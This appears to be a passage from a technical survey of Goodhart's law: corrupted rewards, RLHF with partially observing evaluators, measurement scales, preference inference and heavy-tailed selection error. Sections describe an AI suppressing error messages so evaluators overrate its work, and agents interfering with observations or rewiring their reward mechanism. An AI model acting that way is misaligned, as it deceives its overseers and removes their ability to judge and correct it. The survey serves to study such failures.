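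This remedy works because the errors depend on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. That assumption suits a faulty sensor, but not an evaluator who misjudges the same thing everywhere. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such systematic mistakes probably call for different assumptions. Worley's case seems to be of this kind, because he is the source of every report about his sense of beauty. If he always overrates his friends' paintings, a majority of his reports about them will be too favorable.

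*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) considers repeated readings of the same state and action. If the uncorrupted readings are exact and eventually form a majority, the median of all the readings becomes the true reward. Taking the median would correct for occasional false readings, but it doesn't help the robot in the shower, where every reading is 1.

Even when an agent has the extra evidence, it may not use it well. Nik Khah (2026) tested this on language models in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, using a game in which one of two buttons pays a point. After four rounds, the reported payouts may flip, either because the buttons have swapped or because the reporter has begun to report the opposite of every result. Both explanations predict the same reports, so further reports can't distinguish them. Nik Khah then added a single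 verified record of what one later round paid. Comparing it with the report for that round shows which explanation is right, because in this game a reporter who starts lying lies every time.

Qwen2.5-72B, an older-generation model, identified every lying reporter, but it called an honest reporter a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed and the record matched the report. In the same situation, it answered correctly every time the prompt stated the answer outright, so the errors didn't come from failing to read the prompts. It had to reply with a single letter and no written reasoning, so models that reason first may do better.

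If no richer feedback is available, an agent can partly protect itself by choosing less greedily. Everitt and colleagues tested a form of quantilizer that picks at random among the states whose observed reward reaches some threshold. In a small grid, one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and four good tiles had a true reward of 0.9 each. Q-learning, a standard learning method, had an average observed reward of 0.924 but an average true reward of 0.009. A quantilizer with a threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.915 observed and 0.765 true. With only one good tile, its average true reward fell to 0.049, because the method depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones.

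### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of outputs, a program infers a score from their choices, and the model learns to produce outputs that score highly. Earlier theory assumed that the evaluators see everything relevant, but they don't always. In one early experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when evaluators can't see everything relevant.

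Let s be everything that happens while the AI works, and let O(s) be the part that the evaluator sees. After seeing it, the evaluator gives each possible course of events s′ a probability B(s′ | O(s)). The evaluator then judges the work by its average true utility under this belief:

V(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) U(s′).

This μ is coarse and responds to appearances, because two courses of events that look the same get the same V, however much they differ in U. V is an average of values of U, so the two share units and e = V − U makes sense. The evaluator knows exactly what is good and is uncertain only about what happened. Worley has the opposite problem, since he can see the whole painting but nobody can directly observe how much he values it.

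Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators usually prefer the option with the higher V, and do so more reliably when the difference is larger. Under this assumption, a program that ignores the evaluators' limited view and has unlimited comparisons learns V, up to a constant, instead of U. The trained policy therefore maximises V.

Now compare a policy π_V that is best by V but not by U with a policy π_U that is best by U but not by V. Since π_V has a higher average V and a lower average U, it must also have a higher average error:

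E(e | π_V) > E(e | π_U).

The average error is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. So under π_V, the evaluator either overestimates more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, or underestimates less, which they call *overjustification*. They prove that at least one must occur whenever each course of events always produces the same observation. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail. The adviser is better informed, but the student makes less progress because there is no time left to discuss what to do next.

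Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) state in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that a worse policy can look best only if its error is more favourable than the better policy's by at least the difference in their true utility, U. The proof is essentially a subtraction, so the inequality applies to any proxy in the same units as U, whether or not the AI intends to deceive.

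### How hiding a failure can pay

Lang and colleagues work through a case in which an AI installs a driver and then tries to install a second program. The evaluator sees only a log file. Success is worth 11, stopping after the driver is worth 1, and a failure that appears in the log is worth −4. The AI can also suppress error messages. A hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where r measures how much the evaluator dislikes the concealment, but it leaves the same log as stopping after the driver.

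Let h be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure on seeing such a log. Both courses of events then get

V = 1 − h(5 + r).

If the installation fails, hiding the failure scores better than showing it when this is above −4, or equivalently when h < 5/(5 + r). For example, let r = 5, so the threshold is 0.5, and suppose the installation succeeds 60% of the time.

| Policy | Average U | Average V if h = 0.2 | Average V if h = 0.6 |
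|---|---|---|---|
| Try, and show any failure | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Try, and hide any failure | 3.0 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −1.0 | −5.0 |

A trusting evaluator rewards concealment, but with enough suspicion it would reward the best policy instead. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on this problem, the switch between the two happened exactly where the formula predicts.

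More suspicion isn't always better, though. If the installation succeeds only 20% of the time, trying and showing failures has an average U of −1, so the AI should stop after the driver. But a suspicious evaluator may think the short log conceals a failure. With h = 0.6, stopping has a V of −5, and the AI scores better by making a visible attempt that will probably fail. With h = 0.2, it scores best by trying and hiding any failure. No value of h makes stopping the highest-scoring policy.

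### What a known belief can recover

The learning program might be able to correct for the evaluator's limited view. Suppose that it is given B exactly and has unlimited comparisons. The evaluator's choices depend on U only through the averages in the formula for V, so the program can't detect a change to U that leaves all these averages the same. Lang and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the choices determine U up to a constant and those undetectable changes that can be written as sums of rewards for individual states.

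In the installation case, a success leaves the same log whether or not the AI was suppressing error messages. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only a weighted average of the values of success with and without suppression. A program could wrongly conclude that success is extremely valuable only when messages are suppressed, and it would then train an AI to suppress them. In a second installation example, all changes are detectable and the program can recover U.

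Lang and colleagues compared the two approaches on four small simulated cases. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them, while training that used the evaluator's known belief found it in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the choices did not fully determine U in that case. They also prove that when the choices do determine U, small mistakes about B cause only small mistakes about U.

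All this assumes that evaluators form probabilities over complete courses of events and compute averages from them, which real people don't do. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces complete courses of events with *features*, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball. U is a weighted sum of the features actually present, and V applies the same weights to the features the evaluator believes are present. If the program's model of the evaluator includes the false belief that the hand has grasped the ball, the program can attribute the praise to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball.

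The program still needs a model of which features the evaluator uses and what the evaluator believes about them. With that model, it can recover U if the evaluator's beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré also show that the belief model need not be exact, as long as it is flexible enough to represent everything the true one allows. They suggest building such a model from a large AI model but have not tested the idea.

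They note two further obstacles that remain even if the evaluator can see everything. The evaluator may be unable to judge what they see, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct. The evaluator may also lack full access to their own values and so be unable to give the outcome a number, which is close to Worley's point about beauty.

### When the policy can alter the measurement

Everitt and colleagues assume that the corruption function stays the same while the agent learns, and they leave open what happens if the agent can influence it. Lang and colleagues likewise assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world. They set aside, for example, an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely tells them that the savings are growing.

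*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) removes this restriction. In its model of a person and an AI assistant, the person's observation can depend directly on the assistant's action as well as on the state, so the assistant can change what the person sees without changing anything else.

An agent can interfere more directly by taking over the reward itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that standard reinforcement learning theory places the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment. The agent can then raise its reward only by changing what the mechanism measures. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the agent an action that rewires the mechanism, after which every reward equals some number larger than any genuine reward. The optimal policy is then to rewire whenever possible, because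 nothing else earns as much.

This conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption, but it concerns the policy that earns the most reward, which training may not find. An agent that never has a chance to rewire anything during training gets no direct reward for it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises the possibility of such an agent later working out that all its past rewards came from this mechanism, and then aiming to control it.

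### The measurement functions that other models assume

Most models of Goodhart's law do not write μ down, but their assumptions about U, V and e imply one.

| Assumption of the model | Implied μ |
|---|---|
| V gives the right order but not the right distances | Strictly increasing in U, with no other input |
| The error is independent of U | Adds the same kind of noise at every level of U |
| The error depends on U | Its noise or bias changes with U |
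| V and U are correlated under a base policy | Can respond to irrelevant features, with few limits outside ordinary behaviour |
| Several proxies share errors | Several functions that share some noise or irrelevant inputs |
| V leaves out something that matters | Gives the same V however much of it there is |
| V carries limited information about U | Coarse or noisy |
| A gold reward model stands in for U | A fixed scoring rule that differs from the gold model |

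An evaluator's limited view can lead to several of these. Lang and colleagues point out, for instance, that a score based on limited information may leave out things the evaluator cares about.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a definition in which V and U have a correlation of r under a reference policy (a base policy used for comparison), and reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for V earns less true reward than the reference policy. The correlation assumption is weaker than it may look because it does not limit μ in situations that the reference policy never reaches. An AI could rewrite its own scoring program in those situations without violating the assumption. The other assumptions in the table usually keep μ fixed while the policy improves, and results that rely on a fixed μ do not cover an AI that can choose painting A.

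## What can be compared and inferred when utility has no known scale

The measurement function V = U³ keeps the order of the options but changes the distances between them. This is a distortion only if distances in U mean something, which depends on what kind of scale U has.

### Ordinal and interval scales

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve what they represent. On an *ordinal* scale, such as mineral hardness, only the order matters, so the numbers can be replaced by any strictly increasing function of them. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the relative sizes of the gaps also matter, so the only permitted change is a *positive affine transformation*, which multiplies every number by the same positive constant and then adds a constant.

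Stevens argued that people should use only statistics that stay the same under every permitted change. The median paper in an ordinal ranking remains the median paper whatever numbers express the ranking, but averaging requires an interval scale. He admitted that psychologists often average ordinal scores anyway and get useful results.

A ranking of outcomes gives only an ordinal U. Expected-utility theory gets an interval scale by also using preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a U of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, its U is 4.

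The choice of end points is arbitrary because E[aU + b] = aE[U] + b, so a positive affine transformation never changes which of two gambles has the higher expected utility. Other increasing functions can change it. In the encyclopedia's example, an even chance of 2 or 4 has an expected utility of 3, while an even chance of 0 or 5 has an expected utility of 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but increases the second gamble's expected utility to 5, which is now higher than the first's.

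Even this much uniqueness assumes that the traveller judges gambles by their average utility. If we replaced U with exp(U) and judged each gamble by the geometric mean instead of the average, every choice would stay the same. *Realism and representations in decision theory* makes the corresponding point about degrees of belief, which may be unique under one rule for combining them with utilities but not under all rules.

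### Why the difference between two utilities is undefined

If U and V are each fixed only up to a positive affine transformation, then subtracting one from the other gives

(aU + b) − (cV + d) = aU − cV + (b − d).

Armstrong points out in *All I know is Goodhart* that this family has three degrees of freedom (the scalings a and c and the constant b − d), while an ordinary utility function has two. The extra one matters because changing the ratio of a to c can change which options have the largest difference. The difference between utility and proxy is therefore undefined until someone chooses a common scale. Armstrong does this by treating U and V as particular functions. In his nail factory example, both are counts of objects.

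The invented citation field from earlier shows how much the choice matters. In that field, U has variance 1, the error has variance 3, and the two are independent. If we express quality in a different unit but leave the citation counts unchanged, true utility becomes aU.

| Unit of quality | Correlation of V − aU with U | Correlation of V − aU with V |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0 | 0.87 |
| a = 2 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
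| a = 4 | −0.87 | 0 |

With a = 1, the error averages zero given U, as Smith and Winkler assume, and with a = 4 it averages zero given V, as in Armstrong's symmetric case. Here both assumptions describe the same papers with the same citations. They conflict only if something else fixes the unit, or if some options have noisier scores than others, so that no single unit works for all of them.

For any proxy that is positively correlated with U, there is exactly one unit of U at which the error and U are uncorrelated. We therefore learn nothing about the proxy from the claim that they are uncorrelated until the unit is fixed. The claim that the error is independent of U is stronger, because many proxies have no unit at which it holds.

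Averaging over candidate utilities has the same problem. Armstrong's robot went left because it gave 50.1% probability to the utility that rewards the left square. Doubling the other utility would make the robot go right, even though the doubled utility represents the same preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns of an equivalent problem with adding up two people's utilities. Two travellers may accept the same lotteries even though one would be thrilled to go to Cardiff and the other only considers it the least bad option.

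### Which Goodhart claims survive a change of scale

Some of the usual claims about Goodhart's law depend on the scale of U, so changing only the numbers that express U, with V fixed, can change whether those claims are true. The other claims are unaffected.

| Claim | Survives aU + b? | Survives every increasing change of U? |
|---|---|---|
| U and V have a given rank correlation | Yes | Yes |
| The median selected option is better than the median option overall | Yes | Yes |
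| Selection shifts the whole distribution of U upward | Yes | Yes |
| Selection raises, or lowers, average U | Yes | No |
| U and V have a given ordinary correlation | Yes | No |
| U has light, or heavy, tails | Yes | No |
| The error V − U is independent of U | Generally only if a = 1 | No |

An ordinary correlation can even change sign. Take three papers with U = 0, 1 and 2 and V = 0, 3 and 1. The correlation is 0.33. If the best paper has a U of 10 instead of 2, the ranking is the same but the correlation is −0.10. A definition of strong Goodhart as a negative correlation, like the one in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, can therefore apply on one scale and not on another. The rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases. (Stevens reserved rank correlation for interval scales because it treats the steps between ranks as equal, but its value does not change.)

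The tails of U are just as sensitive. If U is normal, then exp(U) ranks the options identically but has a heavy tail. A one-in-a-million paper is 4.75 standard deviations above average on the first scale and about 116 times as good as the median paper on the second. Independence fails too. If e = V − U is independent of U, then the new error is

V − exp(U) = e + U − exp(U),

which depends on U. Someone who knows only how U ranks the options therefore can't say whether a theorem about light-tailed utility and independent error applies.

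Choices between gambles can distinguish the two scales. On the first scale, a guaranteed U of 2 is better than an even chance of 0 or 3, which averages 1.5. On the exponential scale, the gamble is better, because it averages 10.5 and the guaranteed option is worth 7.4. Anyone who takes the gamble therefore does not have the first utility function. So if U is inferred from someone's choices between gambles, a claim about its tails is partly a claim about that person's attitude to risk.

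The claim that optimisation does harm also needs an interval scale if it is about average utility. Suppose the base policy leads to the encyclopedia's first gamble and the optimised policy leads to its second. Optimisation then lowers average U if the top outcome has a utility of 5 and raises it if that outcome has a utility of 10. The ranking alone is enough to support a claim that one particular outcome is worse than another.

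The most useful claim that survives every increasing change is *first-order stochastic dominance*. Selection has this property if, for every level u,

P(U > u | selected) ≥ P(U > u).

Dominance means that, for every threshold u, the share of selected options with U > u is at least as large as the share of all options with U > u. For any strictly increasing function g, the options with g(U) > g(u) are exactly those with U > u, so changing the scale doesn't affect this inequality. Dominance also implies that selection doesn't lower average utility on any increasing scale for which the averages exist. Conversely, if the inequality fails at some u, selection lowers the average on an increasing scale that rises much more at u than everywhere else combined.

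Dominance holds whenever an option's chance of selection never falls as its U rises. In the citation field, better papers are more likely to pass any citation threshold, so selecting by citations helps on every scale. The size of the benefit, such as the 1.33 for the top 1%, is meaningful only on an interval scale. Some results about harm don't need an interval scale either. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives conditions for proxy failure that require only an ordering of states, or just the set of best states.

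### What the proxy's own data cannot settle

Now suppose that U does have an agreed scale and that V = U + e, where U and e are independent and normal with mean zero. An analyst has millions of values of V and finds that they are normal with variance 1.25. The variances of U and e must add up to 1.25, but the analyst cannot tell from these data how much of it comes from each.

The division of variance between U and e determines Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(e)), the factor by which Smith and Winkler's correction shrinks V to get the expected value of U.

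| | Var(U) = 1, Var(e) = 0.25 | Var(U) = 0.25, Var(e) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of V | Normal, variance 1.25 | Normal, variance 1.25 |
| Expected U per unit of V | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected U when V = 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Correlation of U and V | 0.89 | 0.45 |

Collecting more values of V only improves the estimate of the 1.25. The correlation does not depend on the unit of U, yet it differs between the columns, so the problem isn't just one of units.

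Manheim and Garrabrant use a model of this kind for the regressional effect, and the analyst can't determine the size of that effect from V alone. The analyst doesn't need to know it to pick one of several similar options, but does need it to compare an option with an alternative whose U is known. If that alternative has a U of 2, the option with V = 4 is worth taking in the first column but not in the second.

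If U and e may be correlated, V alone can't show whether expected U rises or falls as V increases. With Var(U) = 1, Var(e) = 3.25 and a covariance of −1.5, V again has variance 1.25, but expected U falls by 0.4 for each unit increase in V. The analyst needs information from outside V, such as a sample of options whose U someone has checked, or several measures with suitably unrelated errors.

### What behaviour cannot settle

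*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer from a person's behaviour which utility function U they are pursuing. The behaviour is the measurement, and the measurement function is whatever turns the person's goals into actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this function the *planner*. The planner P contains all of the person's skills and biases, and the person's policy is π = P(U). They ask whether an observer who knows the policy perfectly, and so can predict every action, has enough information to find U.

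A person's behaviour does not reveal their utility U if their rationality is unknown, because every U is compatible with every policy. For any policy, there is a planner that ignores U and produces that policy. A traveller who always books Cardiff may love Cardiff and choose well, hate it and choose as badly as possible, or care about nothing and book out of habit. Watching a *rational* person in enough different environments can distinguish utilities that lead to the same actions in some of them, but this does not work for someone whose rationality is unknown. Everitt and colleagues' result about arbitrary corruption also applies here, so whatever an AI does, some U compatible with the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the worst possible regret.

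Scientists usually deal with this kind of freedom by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a utility function together. They find three very simple pairs that fit any policy:

- a planner that always produces the policy, with a U of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximises immediate utility, with a U of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
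- a planner that minimises immediate utility, with the negative of that U

Each needs only a few more instructions than a program for the policy itself. No pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on U produces the policy. All three are therefore close to the minimum. A sensible pair also has a twin of about the same length, which consists of −U and a planner that reverses the sign before acting. The twin predicts exactly the same behaviour, but an AI that maximised −U would work against the person. (Program length depends on the programming language, and the argument assumes one in which these operations are short.)

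The sensible pair could still be simpler than the three simple pairs. The shortest program for human behaviour might derive that behaviour from people's actual goals and biases, in which case a preference for simplicity might find them. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt this, but only as a conjecture. A sensible pair has to contain the size of every bias, such as how much the last digits of a social security number affect what people will pay for goods, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, which suggests that the policy alone doesn't contain this information. But the sensible pair could be complicated and still be part of the shortest program for human behaviour, because that behaviour is complicated too.

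A broader objection is that the argument would also rule out physics. Someone could replace the laws of nature with a "law" that lists every event, or add two cancelling minus signs to a good theory, yet physicists do well by preferring simple theories. The comparison seems to break down because an AI trying to satisfy someone's preferences discards the planner and keeps only U, so the minus signs no longer cancel. A physicist uses the whole theory, including both minus signs, and still makes the right predictions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes between attributing preferences to predict people and attributing preferences to satisfy them.

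Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, or beliefs about which utilities are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They think people must share some of these, since people often agree about what others want and when they are making a mistake. A single assumption may not rule out enough. For example, assuming that people do better than chance by their own standards rules out the reversed version of a sensible pair, in which the person works against their own utility, and the person who cares about nothing, but it doesn't rule out the U that rewards whatever the person happens to do.

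The lottery method for measuring U also depends on such an assumption. If the traveller treats a 0.75 chance as 0.6, Bangkok belongs at 0.6 on the scale instead of 0.75.

### If no fact fixes true utility

The discussion so far has assumed that a definite U exists, even if it is hard to find. Some critics doubt this. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. Those choosing between the mug and money gave a median value of $3.12, while those who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. It seems irrational for the value to depend on whether a student already has the mug, but that doesn't tell us whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

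Many economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have preferred after reasoning correctly. Infante and colleagues object that this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has described this agent's psychology. They accept that some cases are clear. If two energy suppliers sell the same product, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has probably made a mistake.

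Defenders can drop the inner agent and define someone's true preferences as those they would have if they were consistent. This definition doesn't select a single U on its own, because the students could become consistent at either price or at one in between. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* answers the inner-agent objection and four others, including the objection that nobody could feasibly reconstruct such preferences.

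In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner takes the sceptical view further. People are physical systems, and inferring what they want requires choosing how to model them. Several models may fit equally well, and Steiner sees no reason to treat one of them as the hidden truth. He proposes comparing inferred values only with other inferred values. Goodhart's law then describes how sets of values that agree in ordinary circumstances start to disagree when an AI pushes the world into unusual states. Steiner would have the AI avoid such states and learn how people want to be modelled. One commenter replied that sometimes every option is unusual, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies.

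A modeller can still make claims that hold for every acceptable U. If any value between $3.12 and $7.12 is acceptable for the mug, then selling it for $10 is a gain and selling it for $2 is a loss, but whether selling it for $5 is a gain depends on which value is used. Likewise, selection by V can be called an improvement if it shifts the distribution upward under every acceptable U, even if these utilities rank the options differently. The modeller can also test whether two inferred utilities that agree under a base policy lead to opposite conclusions about an optimised one, without assuming that either utility is true.

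## Errors independent of true utility, and why their tails matter

Once U has an agreed scale, the simplest model of a flawed measurement is V = U + e, where the error e is independent of U. Optimisation here means keeping only the top fraction α of options, those whose V is at least a threshold t. The effect of strong optimisation depends mostly on how heavy the tails of U and e are.

Independence is a strong assumption. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) give the example of people rating plans for AI safety research. Some properties of a plan, such as a solution to a real problem, improve both the plan and its rating. Others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, improve only the rating. If the two kinds of property are unrelated, the error e is independent of true utility U. A commenter objected that errors are independent when a complex system undergoes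 small disturbances, and strong optimisation isn't a small disturbance. Thomas and Kwa accept that real errors probably violate the assumption, but they wanted to show that optimisation can fail even when it holds.

### Normal errors

Suppose that U and e are both normal with mean zero. Because e is unrelated to U, the covariance of U and V (their correlation before dividing by the two standard deviations) is just Var(U). Now let

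b = Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(e)).

The quantity U − bV has zero covariance with V. For jointly normal quantities this implies independence, so U − bV averages zero at every value of V, and therefore

E[U | V = v] = bv.

Expected U rises linearly with V, without limit. The slope b is Smith and Winkler's shrinkage factor, which is 1/4 in the invented citation field and 1/2 when U and e have equal variances. A comment on Eric Neyman's *How much do you believe your results* points out that the 1/2 applies only when U and V are in the same units. If each is measured in its own standard deviations, the slope is 0.71, because V has the larger standard deviation.

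The correlation within the selected group nevertheless goes to zero as t rises, because the selected values of V bunch up just above the threshold while the spread of U around the line stays the same. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation falls very slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√ln(1/α). If the correlation ρ between U and V is 0.9 across all options, it is 0.54 among the top 1% by V and still 0.36 among the top one in a million. Average U is 2.4 standard deviations above its overall mean in the first group and 4.5 in the second.

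### Why selection cannot do worse than no selection

For other distributions, it helps to ask how likely an option with true utility u is to pass the threshold. It passes if its error is at least t − u. Write S(x) for the probability that e is at least x. Then, because e is independent of U,

P(V ≥ t | U = u) = S(t − u).

A better option needs a smaller error, so its chance of passing is at least as high as that of a worse one. By the dominance argument in the previous section, selection therefore never lowers average U, on this or any other increasing scale. There is also a short direct proof. Take all the options with some particular error x. They pass if U ≥ t − x, and removing the lowest values of U from a group can't reduce its average. By independence, the group's average was E[U] before the cut, whatever x is. Every such group therefore averages at least E[U] after the cut, and so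 does the whole selected set:

E[U | V ≥ t] ≥ E[U].

The proof assumes nothing about tails.

The tail of the error distribution determines how much selection helps. Compare an option of true utility u with one that is better by 1. The better option's chance of passing the threshold t is S(t − u − 1) / S(t − u) times the other's. With normal errors this ratio grows without limit as t rises, so strict selection strongly favours better options. With exponential errors it stays constant. With a power law such as S(x) = 1/x⁴, the ratio is 1.52 when the worse option needs an error of 10, but only 1.04 when it needs an error of 100. Under this power law, errors above 100 are almost as likely as errors above 99, so a difference of 1 in U hardly changes the chance of passing.

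In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated this with firms. Half of the new firms have a skill of 1 and half have a skill of 0, and a firm's performance is its skill plus a fixed amount of luck. In each period, new firms replace the worst-performing tenth of the 50 firms. When luck is normally distributed, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. When luck follows a Cauchy distribution (a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean), the share rises at first and then falls back to about 50%. In that case, firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

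A single selection from a large population with the same two skill levels gives the following shares. The normal and exponential errors each have a standard deviation of 1.

| Options kept | Share with U = 1, normal error | Exponential error | Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Top 50% | 69% | 73% | 65% |
| Top 10% | 87% | 73% | 57% |
| Top 1% | 95% | 73% | 51% |
| Top 0.1% | 97% | 73% | 50% |

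With Cauchy error, the share peaks at 67% when the top 38% are kept. Stricter selection is worse than stopping there, but no worse than picking at random.

Denrell and colleagues found that the decline disappears if firms draw new luck every period. A firm then has to pass many separate tests, none of which requires extreme luck. Heavy-tailed luck was a problem in their simulation because it persisted, as an error does when someone measures each option once and selects on the result.

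### Bounded utility with exponential or power-law error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind for a U that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Let ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of U. Then ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²).

An exponential error has no memory. If it exceeds some value, the average excess is the same whatever that value was. Once the threshold is above 1, every option needs a positive error to pass, and those that pass exceed the threshold by the same average amount whatever their U. The correlation between U and V among them is then exactly zero, and average U stays at

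1/(1 − exp(−λ)) − 1/λ, where λ = √12/ε.

This is El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak Goodhart's law. The paper prints λ = 1/(ε√12), which seems to be a slip, since U has variance 1/12.

For the power law, they give e a density proportional to x^(−β) above some smallest error η. They take β > 3 so that the variance is finite. Now the average excess depends on how large the error has to be. Among errors of at least x, the average is x + x/(β − 2). When t is at least 1 + η, the options with true utility u that pass therefore have an average V of

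t + (t − u)/(β − 2).

This falls as u rises, because a bad option needs a larger error to pass and overshoots by more when it does. The correlation among the selected options is therefore negative, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a strong Goodhart's law. As α goes to zero, the correlation returns to zero and average U returns to 0.5, its value with no selection.

Here are the two cases with an overall correlation of 0.9 and β = 5.

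| Options kept | Average U, exponential error | Average U, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 48% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Top 13% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Top 1% | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Top 0.0001% | 0.86 | 0.54 |

The two proxies have the same correlation with U and do about equally well until selection narrows to the top 13%. Under stricter selection, the power-law proxy loses most of what selection had gained, but never falls below 0.5. The strong Goodhart's law is therefore consistent with the result that selection can't do worse than no selection, because the harm is relative to milder selection. A more accurate proxy delays the decline to a smaller α but doesn't prevent it. As the error shrinks, the correlation among options that pass a threshold of 1 + η approaches −1/(β − 2) if β is above 4, which is close to −1/2 when β is near 4.

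Economists had already found similar reversals. *A Bias of Screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2019) shows that a stricter cutoff on noisy but unbiased assessments can lower the average value of what passes, and applies this to credit ratings and auctions, among other cases. Heinsalu's *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* extends the result to exponential and Pareto (power-law) distributions.

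If the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for normal and exponential errors, a higher V never lowers expected U, whatever the distribution of U. Power-law errors don't meet this condition. *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior* (Chambers and Healy, 2011) shows that for any bounded U that isn't constant, some way of generating the measurements makes a higher reading indicate a lower U. Knowing the range and distribution of U is therefore not enough to show that a higher V is better.

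### When nearly all the selection goes to the error

Thomas and Kwa consider the case where U may have a heavy tail too. They plot each option as a point, with U on one axis and e on the other, and draw contours of equal probability density. The options with V of at least t lie on or beyond a diagonal line, and when t is large they cluster where the density along that line is highest.

Suppose U and e both have densities that fall like exp(−x^c). If c = 2, as for normal distributions, the contours of their joint density are circles, and the circle that just touches the line U + e = V meets it where U = e. With standard normal U and e, a V of 6 is about 8,100 times as likely to come from 3 and 3 as from 6 and 0. Selecting for high V therefore tends to raise both U and e, because a very extreme value of either is so improbable.

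If c = 1/2, the contours curve inwards like a four-pointed star, and only the points of the star reach the line. A V of 6 is now 2.8 times as likely to be split as 6 and 0 as it is to be split as 3 and 3. For a V of 100, a split of 100 and 0 is 63 times as likely as an even split. The change happens at c = 1, where the edges of the contours are straight and parallel to the line, so all splits are equally likely.

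If U and the error have identical heavy tails, an option with a very high V is equally likely to have an exceptional U or an exceptional error. Average U is still about half of V, as with two identical normal distributions, but hardly any single option is near that average. Even a modest advantage for the error changes this. If the tails have the c = 1/2 shape and U has half the scale of e, so that its 99th percentile is half as large, then almost every option with a very high V has an ordinary U. Average U returns to E[U], which Thomas and Kwa call *catastrophic Goodhart*.

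Their theorem gives two main conditions for this result, besides independence:

- The error is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If two independent errors of this kind have a very large sum, almost always only one of them is large. Power laws and log-normal distributions qualify.
- The tail of U is lighter than the tail of e by more than a linear factor. It is enough that P(U ≥ t) / P(e ≥ t) shrinks faster than 1/t^p for some p above 1.

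The conditions have this form because an option can reach a very high threshold t in three ways. First, U and e can both be moderately large, but the first condition makes this negligible. Second, U can be ordinary and e enormous. The tail of e is so flat there that small differences in U don't affect the chance of passing, so U keeps its original distribution. Third, U can be enormous and e ordinary. Such options are rare, but each has a U of about t, so together they add about t × P(U ≥ t) / P(e ≥ t) to the average U of the options that pass. This goes to zero only if the tail of U is lighter than the tail of e by more than a factor of t.

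The opposite result requires an error whose tail is lighter than an exponential. In that case, if U has no upper limit, average U grows without bound as t rises, even if U's tail is lighter than the error's. The advantage of options with higher U over those with lower U grows with t, so options above any fixed level of U eventually make up nearly all of those selected. If e is heavy-tailed but U's tail is heavier by more than a linear factor, the theorem applies with the two swapped, and almost all of the selection goes to U.

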